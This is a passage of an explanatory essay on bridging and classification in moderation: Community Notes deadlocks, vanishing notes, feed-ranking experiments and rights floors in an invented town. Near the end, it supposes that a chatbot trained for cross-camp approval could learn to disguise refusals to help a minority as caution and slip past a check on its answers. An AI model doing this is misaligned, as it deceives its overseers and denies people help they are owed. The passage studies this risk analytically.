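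In data downloaded on 10 June, DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim and eight argued that it was true, but none of the 60 appeared.

Nearly all of these notes had enough ratings, but their raters were deadlocked, according to NoteTracker, a dashboard from Toronto Metropolitan University.

AI didn't break the deadlock. Programs had written 13 of the accurate notes without human help, and these didn't win agreement any more than the rest did. X's own drafting tool at first produced a note that supported the rumour, stating that the results included a batch in which Pratt gained no votes. That was true of the screenshot but not of the count. A later version of the draft was accurate, but it didn't win agreement either.

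DiResta concludes that disagreement along party lines can block a basic fact-check. DiResta also considers whether the raters came mostly from the rumour's own audience, since people usually rate notes on posts they have seen. But the posts had so many views that this seems unlikely to be the main cause. This single case was chosen because it went wrong, so it can't show how often such failures happen, but it does show that strong evidence, even from an official on the believers' own side, may not be enough.

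DiResta has since built an AI program that drafts notes on election rumours for people to rate. Its notes on harmless subjects, such as what causes body odour, have reached helpful status, but raters are hostile to notes explaining that COVID vaccines are safe. X restricts writers whose notes seldom succeed, so DiResta's program has begun to cover health as well as elections to improve its success rate. Human writers have the same incentive. Polarization among raters may therefore reduce the number of corrections people propose as well as the number that pass.

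### The 2026 midterms

On 19 October 2026, two weeks before the American midterm elections, the watchdog NewsGuard looked at 189 posts on X that repeated election claims it had already debunked. A day later, only 13 (6.9%) had a visible note, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). One uncorrected post, up since March with more than 270,000 views, presented a two-hour extension of voting in Dallas County, Texas, as proof of fraud. Another, from a liberal user, carried a doctored image of a pro-Trump billboard. One published note corrected a claim that 30 people in San Diego had registered to vote from mailboxes at a UPS store, explaining that the addresses were homes in the same development.

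The figure of 6.9% happens to match the American one for 2024, but NewsGuard counted posts and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counted notes. NewsGuard's 176 uncorrected posts may include some for which nobody had proposed a note. When de la Fuente and colleagues studied 50 popular false posts about two hurricanes in 2024, only 10% had a published note, and about half of the others had no proposed note. So the 6.9% figure is good evidence that Community Notes left most of the false posts in NewsGuard's sample unanswered, but weaker evidence that disagreement between camps was the cause.

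Meta's Community Notes produced more political notes than one might expect. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that Meta published on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the vote. A language model classified 1,669 of them, about a quarter, as being about American politics, and Mantzarlis agreed with it on 90% of the notes he checked by hand. Some notes corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had barred its professional fact-checkers from flagging.

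This is evidence that notes on politics can win agreement even in an election month. But Mantzarlis found that many gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking facts. Meta also doesn't release the notes that fail, so outsiders can't calculate what share of political notes succeeded or compare it with X's.

The published notes on X have a similar mix of subjects. De la Fuente and colleagues sorted about 27,000 of them and found that 22% concerned politics and conflict, while roughly half dealt with lighter subjects such as culture and entertainment. The notes on conspiracy theories mostly addressed the moon landing, a flat earth, weather control or the attacks of 11 September 2001. Notes were less likely to appear on posts denying election results or on posts about the Great Replacement, a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants.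 Few people on either side will defend a flat earth, but the Great Replacement has a body of supporters and does far more harm to minorities.

Party leaders' statements may affect how divided people are over a claim. After heavy Republican losses in the midterms, Trump at first said he would accept the results, and AP's *False claims of rigged elections are limited* reports that many of his supporters did the same. Researchers told AP that his acceptance may have influenced them, though the scale of the defeat may also have made fraud harder to believe. Within a week Trump was questioning the election's honesty, and talk of rigged elections rose again on X, according to Truthdig's *Election Denialism Is Losing Steam, But It's Not Dead Yet*. Neither report covers notes, but if raters follow their leaders, a correction that could have won support from both sides just after the election might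 fail a few days later, even with the same evidence.

### Notes that disappear

A note can lose agreement after it is published, because publication attracts more raters and X recalculates the scores as new ratings arrive. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024. Of these, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were on posts about politics or health, or on posts by accounts with large followings.

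To find out why, the researchers compared ratings from the four hours before a note appeared with those from the four hours after. The number of ratings rose by 39% after a note appeared, and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. Most of the new ratings were favourable. People whose past ratings resembled the note writer's became more supportive, while those whose ratings had clashed with the writer's became more hostile. These opponents supplied only 7.9% of the ratings over the eight hours, but under the formula a note needs approval from people like them.

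A small drop in the opposing camp's approval can remove a note. Suppose 80% of early raters in camp A and 50% in camp B approve of a note, which gives it an intercept of 0.45. The note appears, and more people in camp B see it. If their ratings lower camp B's approval to 35%, the intercept falls to 0.375 and the note disappears.

Chuai and colleagues reran X's algorithm without the opponents' ratings. Estimated helpfulness rose more for the notes that had disappeared than for those that had stayed up. The researchers conclude that the notes disappeared more because of polarized rating than because of poor quality. They also point out that opponents turned against notes that cited high-quality sources.

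The rerun is less decisive than it looks, because removing hostile ratings will raise almost any note's score. It's also unclear which of the two verdicts was wrong. If the early raters from camp B were unusually open-minded, the note never had the broad support that its publication implied, and the later ratings corrected the error. In that case, the algorithm worked as intended, though readers may still have lost an accurate note.

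Some of the late opposition is organised. De la Fuente and colleagues describe an influencer with more than 100,000 followers who claimed that Hurricane Milton was manufactured, then asked those followers to vote down the note on the post. A surge of "unhelpful" ratings came within the hour, and the note disappeared. Another influencer, Jackson Hinkle, made 24 such appeals in 2024, and half of the posts involved no longer have visible notes. The ISD researchers caution that it's hard to prove what caused each removal.

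### The weight of a few raters

The people who rate the most Community Notes are also among the most partisan. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed 184 million ratings by about 1.3 million people, up to December 2025. A fifth of the raters gave about four fifths of the ratings. The researchers inferred each rater's politics from how they rated notes on Democratic and Republican posts. Many of the least active raters had mixed records, but the most active tenth split sharply into two partisan clusters, with a tilt towards the Republican side.

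To test how much these people matter, Nudo and colleagues reran X's algorithm without the most active raters. With the top ten removed, 4,587 of the 152,565 published notes, or about 3%, no longer qualified for publication, and another 7,768 notes were no longer rated unhelpful. Removing as many ratings at random would presumably change some results too, so not all of this effect comes from partisanship. Even so, ten volunteers out of more than a million have a surprising amount of influence over which notes hundreds of millions of users see.

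The 4,587 notes needed these ten people's ratings to appear, so heavy raters help notes get published as well as block their opponents' notes. The formula is based on agreement between raters at opposite ends of the line, and prolific partisans supply much of the evidence about what raters at each end think. Nudo and colleagues suggest that X could cap each person's activity or give heavy raters less weight. This would make the results less dependent on a few people, but it might also leave more notes without a verdict, at least until other raters took their place.

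### Where the Oversight Board would hold back

In March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board advised the company on which countries should not get Community Notes, or not yet. The Board believes the system has worked best where civil society is robust. Contributors need independent media to cite and must be able to take part without fear. The Board therefore recommended leaving countries with repressive human rights records and weak civil societies out of the initial expansion. It said that before entering them, Meta should show that its privacy protections for contributors hold up against deliberate attack and have a clear policy for police requests for data about who wrote or rated a note.

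The Board thinks notes can help voters find information during elections in countries with free media and an unhindered civil society. Without those conditions, the system might publish misleading notes. The Board advises Meta not to introduce the feature before or during a major election if a country's political institutions face serious risks that Meta's safeguards can't contain. It also advises against introducing the feature in countries in crisis or protracted conflict, where armed groups or governments might manipulate ratings to legitimise propaganda.

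The Board added that Meta should give more weight to harm that notes might cause than to harm they might fail to prevent. This is a sensible rule for a product that Meta has barely tested abroad, but it would keep bridging out of many places where division is most dangerous. People there would need another response to false and hateful posts. The Board was not asked to decide whether Meta should keep its professional fact-checkers, but it expressed serious doubts about how far notes could deal with harmful misinformation.

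### Is silence an honest answer?

Defenders of bridging can reply that a missing note is acceptable because it means only that people who usually disagree could not agree on a correction, not that the platform endorses the post. On this view, a platform that published a note anyway would be claiming an agreement that didn't exist. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that the share of divisive posts left without a note depends on design choices such as the publication threshold. X could lower the threshold, but it would then publish more notes that one side rejects.

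People may also trust Community Notes because notes seldom appear on divisive subjects. De la Fuente and colleagues found that users across the political spectrum appear to trust the system, including some whose own posts have received a note. They suspect this trust would fall if notes appeared more often on divisive subjects. That is a plausible conjecture, though their evidence about trust comes partly from an informal reading of social media posts. Even DiResta, who criticizes how X relies on Community Notes, sees the system as a genuine response to people's distrust of professional fact-checkers. In 2020, many users dismissed the official labels as biased.

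The defence is strongest when the disagreement is about values. If a post argues that state schools should ban all religious dress, raters may split over a note that calls the policy unfair. Readers lose little if the note never appears, because they can follow the argument in the replies.

It is weaker when the dispute is over a fact. Pratt gained 21,870 votes whether or not anyone agreed that he did. The raters did disagree, but a reader who saw the rumour wanted to know about the count. Most readers would not have learned of the disagreement either, because people outside the programme see the same blank space whether raters have deadlocked over 50 notes or nobody has written one.

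X could tell readers that contributors disagree about a post, for instance with a label. This would be more honest than silence. But any camp large enough to block a note could then get the same label on a true post by proposing false corrections and voting for them. Readers would see a county's official results and a misleading screenshot presented as two sides of an open question.

The absence of a note also favours whoever makes the false claim, because Community Notes applies the bridging test to the correction and not to the post. The Los Angeles rumour reached 25 million views without needing support from both camps. This imbalance comes from the way X uses bridging rather than from bridging itself. If X ranked posts as Ovadya proposed, the rumour would have needed that support too, and it would probably have reached few people. Users would then have seen less about the election from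 either side.

The consequences are more serious when the false claim supports taking away someone's rights. Suppose a post in the invented town says that the religious minority forged its ballots in the last election, and a note links to the official check that found them genuine. In camp A, 95% rate the note helpful. In camp B, where most people want to deny the minority the vote anyway, 10% do. The total is 105%, so the note stays hidden. The people who want to disenfranchise their neighbours have kept a false reason for doing so in circulation without having to persuade anyone outside their own camp.

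A chatbot has to reply when someone asks whether the minority forged the ballots, even if no rule about such questions has won support in both camps. It could truthfully say that people in the town disagree, but a user who didn't know about the official check might reasonably take that to mean the ballots were in doubt.

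## How do bridging and classification compare in experiments, and can they be combined?

A bridging system has little to promote when people are deeply divided, and it can let through a prejudice that both camps share. Plain classification might do better in these cases. Researchers have tested versions of both methods on social media feeds by moving or replacing posts and then asking people how they felt about the other political party. The results give some evidence on whether each method reduces hostility between parties, but very little on how well it would protect a minority.

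### Moving antidemocratic posts down the feed

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in November 2025) reports a test of classification on X during the American election campaign of summer 2024. The 1,256 people who completed the study installed a browser extension that left all feeds unchanged for three days, then changed some participants' feeds for seven.

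A small model first picked out the political posts. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, then answered yes or no to whether each post expressed:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for violence against the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
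- unwillingness to have contact with the other party's supporters
- skepticism about facts that favour the other party's view

A post with at least four yes answers counted as hostile. Hostile posts made up about a third of the political posts in people's feeds and a tenth of all the posts they saw. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts down in the feeds of a randomly chosen group, which reduced that group's exposure to them by 91%. In the other experiment, with 529 people, the extension added more hostile posts.

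People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group on a 0-to-100 scale, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to at least three years of change in American partisan feeling. The margins of error are wide (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming), but a real effect is fairly likely because people were randomly assigned and the two changes were similar in size and opposite in direction. People shown fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards.

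The participants were all Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political. The final survey came a day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the warmth lasted. The changes had no clear effect on participants' own support for undemocratic practices or partisan violence.

### Deciding what is antidemocratic

The eight categories came from earlier research on threats to democracy, but Piccardi and colleagues still had to define them for the language model. They defined support for undemocratic practices as "willingness to forgo democratic principles for partisan gain". Their examples included closing polling stations in opponents' areas, attacking the courts' independence and challenging the legitimacy of election results. Few liberals would defend closing the polling stations. But an honest party also challenges a result when somebody has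 rigged the count, and people who attack a court may believe it has already lost its independence.

The last category is much broader. The model could answer yes if a post discussed a controversial issue "with a certain political stance", which describes a large share of political argument.

In the invented town, 40 people in camp B want to deny a religious minority the vote. A furious neighbour might post that camp B's supporters are liars and bigots whom nobody should befriend or work with. This post could easily meet four of the categories: dislike, refusal to cooperate, avoidance of contact and one-sided treatment of facts. A polite post in favour of banning the minority's religious dress from public jobs might meet one or none, because the examples of undemocratic practices concern elections, courts, the press and violence. The classifier would then demote the neighbour's post but not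 the one supporting the ban.

The classifier may have targeted the wrong content anyway, if the aim is to restrain illiberal preferences. In an exploratory analysis, the categories that predicted colder feelings were dislike of opponents, opposition to cooperation and one-sided treatment of facts, not support for undemocratic practices or violence. The treatment may have worked mostly by showing people fewer partisan quarrels.

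Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site that possible concerns about censorship were why "we didn't remove anything". In practice, there was often little difference between moving a post down and removing it. The extension moved a hostile post down by its position times its number of yeses times ten. A post in third place with five yeses therefore dropped 150 places, and the median participant viewed only 94 posts a day.

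### Predicting what both parties would like

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer experiment that included a form of bridging. Over six months around the 2024 presidential election, they changed what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, X and Reddit when using a computer. Each participant either kept the normal feeds or got one of five alternative rankers.

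Together, the five reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's scores vary), which is statistically significant but small. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, partly because they seemed to feel less warmly towards their own.

| Ranker | What it did | How it judged posts | Change in hostility | Significant? |
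|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones both parties should value | Predicted approval | −0.011 | No |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion and curiosity | Content | −0.015 | No |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, threats and outrage | Content | −0.042 | Yes |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Mainly content | −0.020 | No |
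| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | Source and topic | −0.044 | Yes |

Two of the rankers have "bridging" in their names but are classifiers, because they score a post's wording without considering who approves of it. Only Diverse Approval tried to find agreement between camps, and it used predictions instead of ratings from real people. It had GPT-4o-mini predict, on a scale from 1 to 5, how far an average Republican and an average Democrat would each find a post "valuable, interesting, and engaging". A post needed at least 3 from both, and the ranker again used the minimum, favouring posts whose lower score was highest. The experiment's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of planned trials, describes the inserted posts as "expected to be more bridging", which is accurate because the approval was only predicted.

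Predicted approval can differ from actual approval. If the model underestimates how many Republicans would enjoy a post about solar power, the post is left out and no Republican gets the chance to correct the mistake. Stray and colleagues did not systematically check these predictions against real people. Predicting how an "average Democrat" would respond also doesn't show whether a religious minority whose members mostly vote Democratic would object. The simulated jury that chose Supernotes, by contrast, was trained on millions of real ratings.

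A model that predicts approval from the text alone also classifies posts by their content. It predicts whether people would like a post instead of whether the post is intolerant, but the reasons for its predictions are just as hard to inspect. Bridging that relies on such a model therefore still depends on an opaque classifier.

The experiment does not establish that Diverse Approval failed or that classification beat it. Only 3,739 participants in the whole experiment answered the final survey, so the estimate for each ranker is imprecise. The 95% interval for Diverse Approval runs from about −0.046 to 0.024, so its effect could be zero or as large as that of the two successful rankers. Diverse Approval also began on Facebook only two weeks before the election. Because the new posts came from a chosen list of news outlets, officials and civic groups, any effect might be due to better sources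 rather than to agreement between the parties.

Users reported noticeably worse experiences under Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, but not under Diverse Approval. However, Diverse Approval reduced the time they spent on X by half a minute a day, when the average was about three minutes, while the other four rankers seemed to increase it. That reduction would matter to a platform that depends on advertising.

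### Tests closer to real approval

Facebook tried ranking comments higher when more diverse audiences responded well to them, according to internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. *Social media algorithms can be redesigned to bridge divides* (2023), a Nieman Lab article by Luke Thorburn and Aviv Ovadya, gives the main finding, which is that comments with positive engagement from diverse audiences were "much less likely" to be reported for bullying, hate or inciting violence.

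This is probably the best evidence that bridging could push hostile content down without anyone labelling it. It shows that widely liked comments attracted fewer complaints, but doesn't measure how much less abuse people saw once the ranking changed. It also relies on users to report hateful comments. If both camps enjoy a joke about a minority, few people will report it, so it will look harmless in the case where bridging is weakest.

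University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment that compared engagement-based ranking, the usual commercial method, with two alternatives. Bridging favoured posts approved by people across political divides, while the other alternative favoured posts likely to make the group's collective judgment more accurate. Engagement-based ranking left participants with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than either alternative, although they rated its posts as more insightful. The experiment did not test a classifier for hostile posts.

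Researchers combined several approaches in a two-month trial of a feed that reduced the influence of people who post constantly, demoted toxic posts and made constructive dialogue more likely to appear (Northwestern University, 2026). People saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before. The first measure depends on how much someone posts, and the other two depend on what the posts contain. Because the feed applied all three together, it's hard to know which one helped.

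### Why the results don't settle the matter

The 2.11 degrees from Piccardi and colleagues and the weak result for Diverse Approval don't show that classification works better than bridging, because the two studies differ too much. The first figure measures warmth towards the other party after a week, among X users with political feeds. The second is a change in a broader index after months, among users of three platforms, many of whom saw less politics. The classification treatment hid the worst posts, while Diverse Approval replaced all political posts. A fair comparison would randomly assign people from the same pool to a good classifier or to a ranker based on real approval, and measure the same outcomes afterwards.

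These experiments also don't test whether bridging changes what politicians and journalists post, which is largely how Ovadya expected it to work. A browser extension changes what only a few thousand people read, which gives politicians and journalists no reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues accept that a change across a whole platform could have larger effects than their experiment did.

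Even a perfect comparison of this kind would measure warmth between parties, when the question here is tolerance of minorities. The town's two camps might warm to each other on discovering that they both dislike headscarves, and their thermometer scores would improve. Neither study measured support for a minority's rights.

Feeds also differ from votes on shared rules because a demoted post loses its author some attention, whereas a rule that passes binds people who voted against it. To test how the two methods combine values, researchers could repeat Collective Constitutional AI but let some participants vote on the hateful statements that moderators removed. They could then see which of these statements bridging rejects by itself, and ask the people targeted by the statements about those it doesn't reject. Someone would still have to decide whose answers count as evidence of intolerance.

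### Checking proposals before the vote

A designer can combine the methods by adding a rights floor, a set of protections that no vote can override. A floor is stricter than a penalty for hostile content because good reasoning can offset a penalty but can't make up for a breach of the floor. In the ranker that moved up constructive posts and moved down toxic ones, the maximum score for reasoning added 1/6 to a post's total, and the maximum score for attacking people's identity subtracted 1/8. A well-argued attack on a religious minority could therefore rank above a post with neither quality, though in practice it would probably lose more points as an insult or a stereotype.

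Suppose the town's floor guarantees every adult resident the vote and forbids the town to refuse anyone a public job because of religion. Before each ballot, an official removes any proposal that conflicts with the floor, including the proposal to deny the minority the vote. The proposal to guarantee the vote becomes unnecessary. This is a large gain for the minority, because only 11% of camp B supports that proposal, and giving the ten their own camp would not have raised its minimum score.

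The dress ban is harder to judge. Its supporters will say the jobs remain open to anyone who takes off the headscarf at work, while the ten people it targets will say this amounts to refusing them the jobs. If the official agrees with the ten, the ban never reaches the ballot. If not, it passes with a minimum score of 0.64, as before. People can still argue about what counts as illiberal, but the argument now concerns only one proposal out of four, and the official doesn't have to guess anybody's motives.

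The town could avoid the argument by writing a more specific floor, under which nobody may lose a public job over religious clothing. That would stop the ban, but only because whoever wrote the list had already decided the question. It would also stop a ban proposed by people who don't dislike any religion and would ban crosses too.

Checking proposals before counting votes partly answers Robert Goodin's complaint that counting a degrading preference is itself disrespectful, because nobody counts votes for a proposal that has been removed. The hostility behind that preference can still affect other votes, such as one on providing an interpreter at a clinic.

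Taking the dress ban off the ballot has a hidden drawback if software finds the camps from people's votes. The ban is the only one of the four statements on which the ten vote differently from most of camp A, so the remaining votes don't show that they are a separate group. They will be safer from the ban but less visible in any dispute that the floor doesn't cover.

### Checking the winners

The town could instead let everyone vote on every proposal and have the official examine only those that pass. If passing requires support from more than half of each camp, the official would review just road repairs and the dress ban. This would save more work in a large consultation such as Collective Constitutional AI, where most statements never reached the final list.

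The official must still decide whether the dress ban denies people jobs because of their religion, but now overrules 73 of 100 people after they have seen their proposal win. This makes the judgment more open, since everybody knows what the official struck out and can demand a reason. It's worse for the ten, who learn how many of their neighbours wanted the ban, and it doesn't answer Goodin's complaint.

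The timing may also affect how officials interpret the list. Officials who remove proposals before a vote can cut too much without attracting attention, while those who have to cancel a popular result will be tempted to decide that it doesn't quite breach the floor, especially at a company worried about losing customers.

A late check on an AI system might also miss refusals that the system has learned to disguise. If a developer has trained a chatbot to seek approval from both camps, a filter on its finished answers would probably catch a blunt refusal to help the minority, but it might miss one presented as caution about planning law. Removing hostile principles before training would not fully prevent this, because the chatbot could still learn such refusals from the reward.

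### Letting the camps write the floor

People who object to officials or companies writing the list might ask the camps to write it instead. A protection would then join the floor if more than half of each camp approved it. Suppose everyone in the town who rejects the dress ban supports protecting religious dress, and everyone who supports the ban opposes that protection. The upper half of the table gives the minimum scores for adding protections. In the lower half, both protections start on the list and the camps vote on removing them.

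| Proposal about the floor | Two camps | Minority as a third camp |
|---|---|---|
| Add the minority's right to vote | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Add protection for religious dress | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Remove the minority's right to vote | 0 | 0 |
| Remove protection for religious dress | 0.64 | 0 |

If the floor starts empty, neither protection gets onto it. A third camp makes no difference, because camp B's approval is too low either way. The dress ban then passes because nothing on the floor stops it. The minority would get its protection only if the other two camps already wanted to give it. Judging by the polls on religious dress, that might well happen in the United States but seems unlikely in France.

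A vaguer protection might do better. Both camps might approve a right to practise one's religion freely if most of their members didn't think it covered clothes at work. An official would then have to decide whether it does cover them.

Starting with a full list protects the right to vote, because nobody in camp A will agree to remove it. It doesn't protect religious dress, because the 73 people who want the ban are a majority in both camps and can first vote to remove the protection. The protection survives only if the ten people in the minority have a camp of their own. But somebody would first have had to put religious dress on the list and give the ten a camp, and most people in camps A and B have good reason to vote against both.
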